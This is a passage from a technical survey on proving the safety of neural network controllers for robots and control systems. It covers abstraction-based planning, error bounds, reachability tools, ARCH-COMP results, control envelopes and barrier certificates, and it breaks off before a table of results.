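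If only the obstacles move, the robot's transition probabilities stay the same and the planner repeats only this last calculation. *A general-purpose safe manipulator planning framework for diverse environments without retraining*, by Long, Su and colleagues (2026), applies the same principle to a robot arm without training a network for each cell. They build one finite model of the arm and encode each new task by relabelling the model's cells as safe, unsafe or goal. Each command adds a fixed increment to the joint angles, so all the states in a cell move by the same amount and the model is exact over a finite number of steps. A planner then sends commands to the manufacturer's motion functions. On a Unitree G1 humanoid robot, they used the same model to grasp objects, press a lift button and pick a berry.

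### How far off the computed probability can be

The MDP assigns a single probability to a whole cell, but the true probability can vary greatly within it. If the networks in the example apply exactly the central law of P₁, the chance of reaching the goal in two steps is about 85% from x = 2 and practically zero from x = 3, while the MDP gives 58% for both.

Sun and Shoukry bound this difference in their Theorem V.1:

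|true probability − V₀(q, s)| ≤ H·Z·Δ.

H is the number of steps, Z is the number of automaton states, and Δ is the largest value over all cells of

Λη + BLη + √(m(n+1)) R B ρ.

The symbols in Δ are:

- η is the width of the cells and ρ the width of the controller partitions.
- Λ limits how much the distribution of the next state changes per unit of change in the current state, if the action stays the same.
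- B is the corresponding limit per unit of change in the action.
- L limits how much a local network's action changes per unit of change in the state.
- R is the largest distance of any state from the origin.
- n and m are the numbers of state variables and inputs.

The first term covers the distance between the real state and the centre of its cell. The second covers the resulting difference in the network's action, and the third covers the difference between the network and the central law of its partition. The proof needs weight projection for the third term, because without projection the network's laws could be far from the partition.

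Λ, B and L are Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function can change. This proof uses them instead of over-approximation. It works backwards from the deadline, and each step adds at most ZΔ to the error.

For example, if H = 35, Z = 2 and Δ = 0.001, the error is at most 0.07, so a computed probability of 0.95 guarantees a true probability of at least 0.88. The factor Z is unnecessary. The automaton is deterministic, so each next state of the robot leads to only one automaton state, and we can add up the differences once instead of Z times. This would halve the bound to 0.035.

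Making Δ that small is much harder. If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, shifting its mean by a small distance d changes the distribution by about 0.8d/σ. In the running example, σ is 0.1, and near x = 3 the next state changes by 1.6 per unit of x when the action is fixed, so Λ is at least 12.7. With cells of width 1, Δ is also above 12, which is useless as a bound on error in a probability. Lowering Δ to 0.001 would take more than 38,000 cells between 0 and 3, even without the other two terms.

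Less noise makes the bound worse. Halving σ doubles Λ, and a system with no noise has no finite Λ. Over-approximation instead improves with less noise, because a smaller disturbance gives smaller posteriors.

The 2022 paper does not evaluate the bound for its experiments or report their noise levels, Lipschitz constants or computed success probabilities, so readers can't tell what probability of success the theorem guarantees for them. It also includes a procedure that keeps halving the cells and partitions until V₀ reaches a target p from every starting cell. The theorem then guarantees a probability of p − HZΔ, but the procedure never checks whether HZΔ is small, so it can stop while the guaranteed value is still below zero.

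Interval MDPs avoid this separate error term by storing a lower and an upper bound on each transition probability, valid for every state in the cell. The planner assumes the worst values within these bounds. In the example, the probability of moving from q₂ to q₁ under P₁ can be almost anything between 0 and 1, depending on the state and the law, so the guaranteed chance of reaching the goal in two steps is practically zero. On such a coarse grid, this guarantee is no more useful than the bound in Theorem V.1, but the planner never outputs the misleading 58%.

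In *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, Nazeri, Badings and colleagues (2025) build an interval MDP without a formula for the system. They need only noisy records of states and inputs and an upper bound on the system's Lipschitz constant. Their guarantee holds with a confidence level that the user sets in advance.

Riccardi and colleagues use an interval MDP whose actions are sets of inputs, much as Sun and Shoukry's actions are sets of feedback laws. Their planner finds a set of controllers that each complete the task with at least the required probability. At run time, model predictive control chooses the input allowed by this set that minimises a cost function. If this optimisation fails, any other input the set allows preserves the guarantee. They point out that any online control algorithm could choose the input, so a trained network could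 too. In their experiments, having this choice of inputs lowered the value of the cost function but slightly reduced the guaranteed probability.

### Tests in new workspaces

Sun and Shoukry trained 658 local networks for a simulated wheeled robot in a single workspace. Each network had one hidden layer of six units and trained for 800 episodes of reinforcement learning, with one projection at the end. Training all the networks took 2,368 seconds, or 3.6 seconds per network. They then tested the planner in five workspaces not used in training, and all the plotted trajectories reached the goal without hitting an obstacle.

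In one of these workspaces, the trajectory took 35 steps and needed 28 networks that were not in the library. The program trained them in 10.5 seconds, using 80 episodes each. At least 28 of the 35 steps therefore used a network trained after the task was known. The library provided the starting weights for these networks, but the paper does not compare this with training them from random weights for 80 episodes.

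Training the missing networks is only part of the delay when a new task arrives. The planner also has to build the MDP, if the robot's dynamics have changed, and choose the networks. Separate scaling tests give an idea of the time on one processor core:

| Cells | Partitions | Building the MDP | Choosing partitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 10.1 s | 21.8 s |
| 1,000 | 900 | 13.3 s | 193.2 s |
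| 4,096 | 100 | 145.6 s | 383.8 s |
| 4,096 | 900 | 164.6 s | 3,444.4 s |

The number of partitions has little effect on the time to build the MDP because the program considers only 25 partitions per cell. To choose these 25, it trains a network to imitate an expert and keeps the partitions whose central laws give the actions closest to the network's at the centre of the cell. Choosing among the partitions takes almost an hour in the largest case, so fast adaptation depends on a fairly coarse grid.

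Sun and Shoukry also tested the planner on PiCar, the small robot car from the 2021 experiments. In one test they removed part of an obstacle after the first lap, and the planner switched to other networks and found a better route.

In another test they compared it with PEARL, a meta-reinforcement-learning method. Such methods train on many tasks so that the controller can adapt to a new one from a little data. The four training workspaces differed only in the position of two obstacles along one axis. The three new workspaces required routes that pass the obstacles on different sides, so a successful training route could not be gradually bent into any of the new routes without crossing an obstacle.

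The car reached the goal safely in all three new workspaces with Sun and Shoukry's planner. PEARL's controller was safe in a training workspace after collecting two trajectories there, but it was still unsafe in the new workspaces after collecting 100 trajectories in each.

The comparison favours the planner, which receives a map of the obstacles and a model of the car, while PEARL has to infer the change from the trajectories it collects. Sun and Shoukry also chose these workspaces because earlier research had shown that meta-reinforcement learning has trouble in them. The result shows the value of planning with an explicit map, but it does not separate that benefit from the benefit of training and projecting local networks.

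The reported tests cover reach-avoid tasks and laps of a track. None requires the robot to visit several places in a set order, so they hardly test the automaton. More recent work on learned controllers does test such sequences. *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) evaluates reinforcement learning on unseen formulas such as "avoid a until b, then avoid c until d, then avoid e until f". In *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (2026), a robot learns simple behaviours from demonstrations and combines them into new sequences when it receives its instructions.

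### A network that narrows the search

A trained network can also speed up the construction of an ordinary symbolic controller, one that applies a constant input in each cell. The usual method computes transition probabilities for every combination of cell and input. Sun and Shoukry (2021), in *NNSynth*, use a network to decide which inputs are worth considering. Their algorithm works as follows:

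1. Train a network by imitation or reinforcement learning.
2. Record its action at the centre of each cell.
3. Build an MDP that contains only these actions and others close to them.
4. Find the best input for each cell by working backwards from the deadline.
5. If the average probability of success over all cells is high enough, stop.
6. Otherwise, train a network to imitate the new controller, train it further on the expert's data and return to step 2.

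Step 6, called lifting, gives the next round of training a better starting point, because the search may have found good actions that the network missed.

The final controller is a table of inputs, and the program uses the network only to find it. A bad network cannot inflate the calculated success probability, because step 4 calculates it from the model. But a bad network can make the search fail even if there is a good controller that uses the inputs the program left out.

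As in the neurosymbolic planner, the MDP uses only the centre of each cell, so the guarantee needs an error bound. Here the bound is λ·H·A·L, where λ is the cell width, H the number of steps, A the volume of the state space and L the Lipschitz constant of the next state's probability density. The computed average must exceed the required probability by this amount. The guarantee also covers only the average over starting states, so the chance of success from some of them may be much lower.

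The paper does not compute the bound for its benchmarks, but it gives the numbers needed to do so for the first, a robot in a square 20 units wide. The cells are 0.5 wide, the task lasts 16 steps and the noise has a variance of 0.75 in each direction. L is then about 0.149, and the bound is 0.5 × 16 × 400 × 0.149, or about 476. Two probabilities can differ by at most 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the robot, and the reported 96% is only the MDP's success rate.

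### Where the reported speed-up comes from

Sun and Shoukry compared NNSynth with AMYTISS, a tool that Lavaei, Khaled and colleagues (2020), in *AMYTISS*, designed to build such controllers on parallel hardware. The second benchmark keeps the temperature of five connected rooms within a narrow range, and the third limits the traffic on five stretches of road. Both programs ran on one processor core:

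| | Robot | Room temperature | Road traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Steps | 16 | 8 | 7 |
| Cell-input pairs | 705,600 | 3,429,216 | 125 million |
| Average success in the MDP | 96% | 95% | 80% |
| NNSynth | 49.0 s | 319.1 s | 367.7 s |
| AMYTISS | 108.4 s | 34,640 s | 23,100 s |
| Speed-up | 2 times | 108 times | 62 times |

The smaller search accounts for only part of these gains. In the room benchmark, NNSynth considers 49 of the 441 inputs in each cell, or one ninth, but runs 108 times faster. Something else must account for the remaining factor of about 12.

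Memory is one possible cause. Lavaei and colleagues' own version of the room benchmark, with the same 7,776 cells but 36 inputs per cell, used 3.3 gigabytes. With 441 inputs per cell it would need about 41 gigabytes, but Sun and Shoukry's laptop had 32. They may have had to run AMYTISS in a mode that saves memory by recalculating the transition probabilities at every time step.

The restriction to one core also affects the comparison. Lavaei and colleagues' version took 108 seconds on a laptop processor with 12 threads and 1.9 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor. If the time grows in proportion to the number of inputs, the larger version would take about 22 minutes on the laptop, which is four times slower than NNSynth on one core, and 23 seconds on the graphics processor, which is 14 times faster.

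The traffic benchmark differs from the original in a way that favours NNSynth. Lavaei and colleagues allow each of the two traffic lights to be red or green, which gives four inputs, and divide the state space into about 17 million cells. Sun and Shoukry use 12,500 cells and 10,000 inputs. NNSynth saves time by skipping inputs, so it gains much more from the second version. The 50- to 100-fold speed-up over AMYTISS is therefore real for problems with many possible inputs and limited hardware, but it does not hold in general.

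Further experiments show how much the search improves on the network. Sun and Shoukry varied the number of inputs that NNSynth considers in each cell:

| Inputs per cell | Robot success | Robot time | Room success | Room time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 55% | 21.4 s | 65% | 106.2 s |
| 16 | 81% | 23.5 s | 94% | 210.3 s |
| 49 | 90% | 31.2 s | 95% | 324.0 s |
| 100 | 96% | 48.1 s | 95% | 630.9 s |

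The network's suggestions were poor for the robot, and most of the success came from searching near them. In the room benchmark, 16 inputs were almost as good as 100 and took a third of the time.

They also tested lifting on the robot. A single round with 250 passes through the training data gave a success rate of 54%. With five rounds of 50 passes each, the success rate after each round was 30%, 64%, 82%, 88% and 90%. Both versions made 250 passes, but the five-round version also ran the search five times and learned from its results. The test therefore shows that the loop helps, but not that it takes less computation to reach a given success rate. The main robot result did not depend on lifting, because NNSynth found its controller in the first round.

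Researchers have since used learned models to guide the search for controllers of systems that are discrete from the start, such as a group of interacting machines. These systems can have an enormous number of combined states, so the program explores them one at a time until it finds a controller. *Graph Contextual Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Directed Controller Synthesis* (2025) trains a policy to choose which state to explore next, using a neural network that takes in the graph explored so far. *Robust Exploration in Directed Controller Synthesis via Reinforcement Learning with Soft Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) combines several learned models to make such a policy more robust. As in NNSynth, the learned model directs the search, and poor guidance wastes computing time.

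## Proving an ordinary network safe after training

The methods described so far shape the controller to suit the proof. Many engineers would rather train a single ordinary network, with whatever architecture and reward work best, and look for a proof afterwards. For a limited number of steps, the usual approach is closed-loop reachability, which over-approximates the set of states the system can reach under the trained network. For unlimited time, one approach checks the network against rules already proved safe, and another trains a second network to serve as the proof.

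### Following a set of states

A reachability tool starts with a set of states and repeats two steps:

1. Bound the actions that the network can output anywhere in the set.
2. Bound the next states that these actions can lead to, which form the new set.

The result depends heavily on the kind of bound used in step 1. In the running example, x⁺ = x + 0.1x² + u with an obstacle above 3, take the network N(x) = −0.48x + 0.08 max(x − 2.5, 0) and the starting set [2, 3]. On this set, the network's actions range from −1.4 to −0.96. A tool that keeps only this range must assume that any of these actions can occur at any state in the set, so it computes a next state between 1 and 2.94. One step later, the computed range of states extends to 3.32, which is inside the obstacle.

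A tighter bound keeps the link between state and action. On [2, 3], N(x) differs from the straight line −0.44x − 0.09 by at most 0.01. Replacing the network with this line and an error interval of ±0.01 gives almost exact results:

| Step | True states | Range of actions only | Line plus error interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 to 2.5 | 1 to 2.94 | 1.42 to 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.96 to 1.93 | −0.28 to 3.32 | 0.94 to 1.93 |

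POLAR, the tool from the first section, works the same way but uses polynomials instead of straight lines. It also approximates the solution of the plant's differential equation with a polynomial and a second error interval. Tian and colleagues call such methods white-box because they need the network's weights and activation functions.

### How the errors grow

The error interval stays small only while the set is small. The network bends more over a wider set, so the polynomial fits it less well. The larger error then widens the next set.

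In the two-dimensional example of Tian and colleagues, the plant is ẋ₁ = x₂ − x₁³, ẋ₂ = u. Both variables start between 0.7 and 0.9, and the goal is a square 0.4 wide. A thousand simulated trajectories all stay within a region far smaller than the one POLAR computes. Most of this overestimate comes from the network, because POLAR's error interval for the network jumps from ±0.98 to ±4.47 in one step, while its interval for the dynamics grows only from ±0.17 to ±0.46.

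BBReach, a tool by Tian and colleagues, avoids the problem for networks whose only input is which cell the state is in. For an ordinary network, the usual remedy is to split the starting set into smaller pieces and follow each one separately, which multiplies the computation.

### What current tools can prove

ARCH-COMP is an annual competition in which researchers run verification tools on shared problems. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the latest results for neural network controllers. Four tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach, ran on the same 64-core server. Not every tool attempted all 12 problems:

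| System | State variables | Time covered | Control steps | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 s | 50 | proved by all four tools |
| Cart with a rotating weight | 4 | 5 or 20 s | 10 or 20 | proved for all three controllers |
| Unicycle | 4 | 10 s | 50 | proved |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 s | 20 | proved by three tools |
| Attitude of a rigid body | 6 | 3 s | 30 | proved |
| Robot navigation | 4 | 6 s | 30 | proved for both controllers |
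| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | 50 | proved by two of three tools |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 0.4 or 1 s | 20 | one controller proved, one disproved |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 3 | 10 s | 10 | depends on the initial climb rate |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | 20 | disproved |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 10 s | 500 | proved only for a smaller starting set |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | 40 | unsolved |

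The unsolved cases failed because the bounds became too loose, so the tables list them as "unknown" rather than as timeouts. On the docking problem, CORA ran for only 95 seconds. The simulated trajectories looked stable, but the set CORA computed "explodes over time". The number of state variables doesn't reliably predict how hard a problem is. Docking has only four and its dynamics are simple, but its speed limit is nonlinear in the state variables because speed and distance are both square roots of sums of squares. The cart-pole controller acts 50 times a second for 10 seconds, so errors can compound over 500 steps.

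Shrinking the starting set makes verification easier but the result much weaker. CORA verified the cart-pole controller after reducing each side of the starting box to 40% of its length, which leaves 2.6% of the volume. JuliaReach could verify the quadrotor controller only from a box one hundredth as wide in each of six directions. CORA verified it from the full starting set in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach split that set into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes.

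Even the original starting sets are small compared with the region an abstraction covers. The unicycle's box is 0.05 wide in each position coordinate and 0.01 radians wide in heading. Covering a 10-by-10 area and every heading would take about 25 million such boxes, and that is for one narrow range of speeds. JuliaReach needed 7 seconds for one box, so all of them would take more than five years at that rate.

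For the single pendulum, the verification result depended on how the tools modelled the controller's timing. Three tools proved the controller safe when it updates its action every 0.05 seconds. Immrax, which models the network as reacting continuously, found a trajectory that violates the specification.

Training also affects how easy a network is to verify. The navigation problem has two controllers, one trained with standard reinforcement learning and one trained on whole sets of states so that small changes in the state affect it less. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the standard controller and 2.3 seconds to verify the set-trained one. JuliaReach could verify only the set-trained controller.

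Verification tools have improved mostly in speed since the 2025 competition. JuliaReach cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14, but Sasaki and colleagues report essentially the same set of solved problems. None of the networks has more than a thousand neurons.

### Checking the network against a proved envelope

The longest of these proofs covers 20 seconds, but a car's cruise control has to be safe however long the trip lasts. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) prove safety for unlimited time by analyzing the vehicle and the network separately. They start from a control envelope, a rule that lists the acceptable actions in each state. They use a theorem prover to show that the vehicle stays safe forever whichever of these actions are chosen. They then only have to check that the network always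 chooses an acceptable action.

In their cruise-control example, p is the gap to the car in front and v is the rate at which the gap changes, so v is negative when the car is catching up. The controller acts at least every T seconds, and full braking raises v by B per second. The proof rests on the invariant

p > 0 and p ≥ v²/(2B),

which means that full braking can still prevent a collision. The envelope always permits full braking. It permits another action only if full braking will still be enough T seconds later and the cars cannot collide in the meantime.

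Teuber and colleagues use B = 100 and T = 0.1. At p = 5 and v = −25, the required gap is 625/200 = 3.125, so the state satisfies the invariant. Without braking, the gap would shrink to 2.5 by the next decision, but the required gap would still be 3.125. The envelope therefore requires the network to brake, raising v by more than about 21.6 per second.

The proof uses differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that combine control decisions with differential equations, so the proof also covers the motion between decisions. ModelPlex, an existing method, turns the envelope into a formula about the state and the action. The network passes the check if its action satisfies this formula at every state that satisfies the invariant. By Theorem 2 of the paper, the closed loop is then safe for unlimited time. The argument is the same induction as in Sun and Shoukry's Theorem 5, with the invariant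 in place of the safe cells and the envelope in place of the safe partitions. Because the check covers only a single decision by the network, no error can build up from step to step.

These formulas contain squares and products, but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. NCubeV, Teuber and colleagues' tool for ReLU networks, encloses the curves between straight pieces and passes the resulting linear problems to an existing verifier. If the verifier reports a possible violation, NCubeV examines the linear region that contains it. The network is a single affine function there, so an exact solver can decide whether the violation is real. Given enough time, the method always returns either a proof or a real violation of the envelope.

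### Results for cars and aircraft

NCubeV took 124 seconds to prove a cruise-control network with four hidden layers of 64 units safe for unlimited time throughout the chosen range of states, except for a small region with gaps below 0.08. Teuber and colleagues had retrained this network after an earlier version failed. NNV, a closed-loop reachability tool, needed 711 seconds to prove safety for 0.1 seconds from 0.009% of those states. Three other reachability tools proved nothing. The comparison favours NCubeV because the envelope's proof had already dealt with the car's motion, which the other tools had to analyse together with the network.

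NCubeV also checked a set of networks that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft. Each network has six hidden layers of 45 units, and the previous advisory determines which network is active. Teuber and colleagues used an envelope that earlier researchers had proved safe, and considered every allowed state in which the other aircraft flies level. They left out advisories that report no conflict.

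The networks for two previous advisories, "do not climb" and "do not descend", passed in about 20 minutes each. The other six failed. In one case, the network tells the pilot to descend after an earlier instruction to climb, and six seconds later the aircraft pass dangerously close to each other. NCubeV found the first violation in each failed network in 2 to 83 minutes. Listing all the linear regions with violations took 4 to 5.5 hours per network and produced 5,259 to 49,428 regions.

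The envelope may forbid some safe actions, so violating it does not always lead to a collision. Even so, the search can expose faults that ordinary testing misses. Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer an airship in changing wind. It performed very well on average, but they found with NCubeV that it was unsafe in large parts of its input space because of gusts that rarely occur.

The main requirement is a control envelope that has been proved safe. Such envelopes exist for well-studied problems such as cruise control and collision avoidance, but not for every new robot. The largest networks verified with NCubeV by 2024 had 270 ReLUs.

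### A certificate in place of an envelope

When no envelope is available, a neural network can learn the proof instead. A Lyapunov barrier certificate is a function V that assigns a number to each state. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, require three conditions, for some constants α > β and ε > 0:

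- V(x) ≤ β at every starting state.
- If V(x) ≤ β and x is not in the goal, the next state x′ satisfies V(x′) ≤ V(x) − ε.
- V(x) ≥ α at every unsafe state.

V starts at β or below and falls at every step until the system reaches the goal, so it cannot rise to α before then. If V also has a lower bound, it cannot fall by ε forever, so the system must eventually reach the goal. This proves liveness in the strict sense, which sets no deadline for reaching the goal.

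In the running example with u = −0.4x, the function V(x) = x is a certificate for starting states between 1 and 2.9, with α = 3, β = 2.9 and ε = 0.3. The proof does not require dividing the state space into cells. Outside the goal, the state falls by 0.4x − 0.1x² per step, which is at least 0.3 for every x from 1 to 2.9. Since V has at most 1.9 to fall, the certificate implies arrival within seven steps, and the actual worst case is six.

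For complex systems, finding a suitable V by hand is hard. Mandal and colleagues train a network to represent V and adjust the controller along with it:

1. Train a controller by reinforcement learning.
2. Train the controller and V together on sampled states until every sample satisfies the conditions with a small margin.
3. Use Marabou, a neural network verifier, to search for any state that violates a condition.
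4. If there is one, add nearby states to the samples and return to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

Each counterexample can change the controller as well as the certificate, so this is not purely verification after training. The loop may never stop, but if it does, both networks have passed a complete check.

Marabou only has to check one step of the system at a time, because the second condition compares V at two successive states. Checking the controller directly over 50 steps would require 50 copies of it in the same query.

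### The spacecraft results

Mandal and colleagues tested the method on a spacecraft that must dock with another without exceeding a speed limit. The limit is 0.2 metres per second plus a small allowance that grows with distance. The state consists of two position coordinates and two velocities, and the goal is a square with sides of 0.7 metres. The controller has two hidden layers of 20 units each, and the certificate has two hidden layers of 30 units each.

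Ordinary certificates were very hard to train, so Mandal and colleagues used what they call filtered certificates. These fix V at −10 in the goal and 1.2 in the unsafe region, and use the network to compute V only elsewhere. The third condition then holds automatically.

They also trained chains of filtered certificates to cover larger areas. The first controller guides the spacecraft to the goal from a small area. The second starts farther out and only has to reach a state where the first certificate is at most β, and so on outwards. A simple program switches from each controller to the next one inwards.

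They made five attempts at each task, with a limit of 12 hours per attempt:

| Starting positions | Ordinary | Filtered | Chain, last stage | Shortest total time for a chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| within ±2 m | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | – | – |
| within ±3 m | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2.4 hours |
| within ±4 m | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1.6 hours |
| within ±5 m | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1.8 hours |
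| within ±11 m | – | – | 5 of 5 | 5.7 hours |

The total times count only the fastest attempt at each stage, so they understate the computing needed.

The proof of docking gives almost no information about how long docking takes. Mandal and colleagues set β = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁷, so V could take up to 110 million steps to fall from 1 to −10. In simulations of controllers trained without the loop, docking usually took 50 to 60 steps.

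Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024) prove docking by another method, k-induction, in a companion paper, *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*. The method checks k consecutive steps from an arbitrary state instead of following trajectories from the start. To make this possible, they simplified the task and the training. The spacecraft starts within 5 metres instead of 150, and the reward measures distance as |x| + |y| to match the quantity in the induction proof. They also tried several forms of forward and backward reachability, but all failed on this problem.

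These results do not solve the docking problem in ARCH-COMP. In that problem, the spacecraft starts 70 to 106 metres away along each axis, and the tools have to verify a fixed network with two hidden layers of 256 units, whereas Mandal and colleagues could choose a small network and retrain it until the proof succeeded.

### What a thousand clean runs can prove

A statistical guarantee is an alternative when formal methods are too slow or imprecise. In *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025) train a network to keep a simulated car close to a planned route. They compute a sequence of sets along the route so that some action can always move the car from each set into the next despite disturbances, and training rewards those actions. But the network may not have learned such an action everywhere, so they state that it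 "does not possess formal safe tracking guarantees". They judged reachability tools impractical for the many time steps of a tracking task.

They use conformal prediction instead, which turns a set of test runs into a probabilistic guarantee about the next one. Each run's score is the total distance by which the car strays outside a sequence of safe boxes and misses the target at the end. For each of three routes, they simulated 1,000 runs with random starting states and disturbances, and every run scored zero.

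If a new run comes from the same random process as the 1,000 earlier ones, then before anyone sees the results, each of the 1,001 runs is equally likely to be the worst. The chance that the new run scores worse than all the others is therefore at most 1 in 1,001, which is where the 99.9% guarantee that Xu and colleagues report comes from. The simulations took about 25 seconds per route, and the calculation works for a network of any size.

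The 99.9% is an average over all possible test results, so it does not bound the failure rate of this particular controller. The spiked controller from the first section fails from one starting state in 320, yet it would pass all 1,000 random tests about 4% of the time. It would then receive the same 99.9% guarantee even though its true success rate is 99.7%. For a particular controller, 1,000 tests without a failure imply a failure rate below 0.3% with 95% confidence.

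The guarantee also applies only if future conditions resemble the tests. Xu and colleagues drew the disturbances independently at each step, so a steady push in one direction almost never appears in their runs. They did make the tests more demanding by allowing disturbances up to three times as large as the bound in the car's model. A formal proof covers every sequence of disturbances within its bound, however unlikely, and every starting state, including the narrow spike.

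### Compared with abstraction during training

Verification after training can accept networks that weight projection would change, such as the one in the worked projection example, which was already safe on [2, 3]. Following its reachable set shows that it also takes the system from anywhere in [1, 3] to the goal within eight steps, so the designer can keep it unchanged. Verification after training also works for a network that is a single continuous function with sigmoid or tanh units, which the projection does not handle.

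These methods also need no fixed grid, so they can avoid some of the computation that extra dimensions add. All four ARCH-COMP tools verified the six-variable cruise-control problem in under four seconds, whereas a grid with ten intervals per axis would need a million cells. But such a grid would cover far more starting states, and its safety proof would hold for unlimited time. NCubeV and the certificate methods also prove safety for unlimited time, without a grid, but NCubeV needs a proved envelope and the certificate methods need a certificate that training can find.

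The drawback is that a trained network may not pass verification. Before using certificates, Mandal and colleagues trained four spacecraft controllers, each with two layers, and simulated each from 4,000 starting states. The network with 16 units per layer stayed within the speed limit in 30% of the runs, the one with 32 in 5%, the one with 64 in all of them, and the one with 200 in 92%. All four networks docked in every run, so a designer could not have told from docking success which ones would be safe.

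## Networks that see only which cell they are in

A reachability tool has to bound a network's output over a whole set of states, and these bounds cause much of the tool's error. If the network outputs the same action for every state in a cell, the tool doesn't need these bounds. It can query the network once per cell and ignore its weights. To build such a network, researchers put a fixed layer in front of an ordinary network, which they train as usual.

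### Rounding the state to its cell

Tian and colleagues call this first layer an abstraction layer. It replaces each state variable x with the lower and upper limits of the interval that contains it. If L is the smallest value of x and d is the cell width, the two limits are

L + d⌊(x − L)/d⌋ and L + d⌊(x − L + d)/d⌋,

where ⌊z⌋ means z rounded down to a whole number. With L = 0 and d = 0.1 for both variables, the state (0.35, 0.25) becomes the four numbers 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3. The state (0.39, 0.21) gives the same four numbers, so the network outputs the same action.

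The layers after the abstraction layer can have any size and any activation function. The training program only has to keep the first layer's weights fixed. Rounding has no useful gradient, but training doesn't require one because there are no weights to learn before the abstraction layer.

In the running example, x⁺ = x + 0.1x² + u, with cells of width 1, the network receives the pair (2, 3) in place of the state 2.7. If it outputs −1.2 for this pair, it does so for every state in [2, 3), and the next state lies between 1.2 and 2.7. Bounding the next state for the whole cell therefore takes only one query to the network and a calculation with the plant model.

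### Turning the trained network into a graph

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning on Abstract Domains*, used standard reinforcement learning to train networks that take a cell as input, then built a finite-state abstraction of each closed loop. Their program computes the network's action in a starting cell, widens the set of possible next states to account for disturbances, and adds an edge to every cell those states may be in. It repeats this for each new cell until none are left. Spot, an existing model checker, then tests whether every path in the graph satisfies a formula in linear temporal logic. A cell counts as meeting a condition only if every state in it does.

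A proof shows that the cell containing the real next state is always among the computed successors. However, the published pseudocode adds an edge only when it leads to an unvisited cell, so it omits self-loops and all other edges back to visited cells. A safety check still works, because it depends only on which cells are reachable, but a liveness check could pass even though the system can cycle forever. The later version of the algorithm adds every edge.

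The designer also has to choose the cell width in advance. Smaller cells let the network perform better but make the graph larger.

### Splitting cells where the proof fails

A year later, Jin, Tian and colleagues, in *Trainify*, automated this choice. Their tool starts with large cells and repeats four steps:

1. Train the network on the current cells.
2. Build the graph and check the required properties.
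3. If they all hold, stop.
4. Otherwise, split the cells where a property fails and return to step 1.

The properties are written in ACTL, a temporal logic whose formulas must hold on every path. The network takes a cell's bounds as input, so the same network can handle cells of different sizes. A search tree finds the cell that contains a given state.

The running example shows why splitting can help. Suppose the cells are [1, 2) and [2, 3) and the goal is [0, 1). With any constant action, the next states from [1, 2) span an interval of length 1.3, which cannot fit inside the goal. As long as the system stays between 0 and 3, some of these states must fall back into [1, 2). The cell therefore has a self-loop whatever the network learns, and the proof of arrival fails. With cells half as wide, these actions work:

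| Cell | Action | Next state | Cells it may enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | −0.8 | 0.3 to 0.925 | goal |
| 1.5 to 2 | −1 | 0.725 to 1.4 | goal, 1 to 1.5 |
| 2 to 2.5 | −1.2 | 1.2 to 1.925 | 1 to 1.5, 1.5 to 2 |
| 2.5 to 3 | −1.5 | 1.625 to 2.4 | 1.5 to 2, 2 to 2.5 |

Every path now reaches the goal within four steps, but the network still has to learn suitable actions. If it outputs −0.3 in the lowest cell, some states stay there and the check fails again. Trainify would then split the cell, although a different action would have been enough. A failed check can mean that the cell is too large, that the action is bad or that no controller can satisfy the property, and Trainify splits the cell in all three cases.

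Jin and colleagues also do not test whether a counterexample is real. The graph may contain a path that no trajectory follows, and such paths are hard to detect because only the cell containing the starting state is known, not the state itself. Skipping this test leads to extra rounds of training and checking, which they accept.

### Why the loop may never end

There is no proof that Trainify's loop terminates. The loop cannot terminate if the property is impossible to satisfy. It may also run forever when a suitable controller exists, because Trainify halves cells only along the variables that the property mentions. It does this to avoid the 2ⁿ smaller cells that halving a cell along all n variables would produce.

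The mountain car, a standard test problem, shows what can go wrong. An underpowered car has to reach a hilltop at position p = 0.45. With velocity v and acceleration a, the model in the paper's worked example is

p⁺ = p + v,
v⁺ = v + a − 0.0025 cos(3p).

If the car is in the cell with p from 0 to 0.2 and v from 0 to 0.02, and a = 0.001, its next position lies between 0 and 0.22 and its next velocity between −0.0015 and 0.0189. This box overlaps the cell, so the cell has a self-loop. The property "the car eventually reaches the hilltop" depends only on position, so Trainify cuts the cell into p from 0 to 0.1 and p from 0.1 to 0.2. Both halves keep a self-loop, because one step changes the velocity by far less than 0.02. Further cuts along p don't remove the self-loops, and neither does accelerating to the left or not at all.

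The real car cannot stay in this cell, because its velocity falls by at least 0.001 at every step. Splitting the cell along v could show this, but Trainify never does so for this property, so the proof can succeed only if the network learns to keep the car out of the cell, for example by crossing these positions faster. Jin and colleagues did prove the property for two networks.

In the same example, the paper gives a box with next velocities from −0.0035 to 0.0165, which leaves out the fastest real successors. Trainify computes these limits with numerical optimisation software. If the optimiser stops short of the true extreme, the box is too small and the graph may lack an edge that the proof depends on.

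### Six control tasks

Jin and colleagues tested Trainify on six standard problems and trained a second set of networks on exact states for comparison. The rewards below are averages over 100 runs. Where there are two figures, the first is for a smaller network and the second for a larger one:

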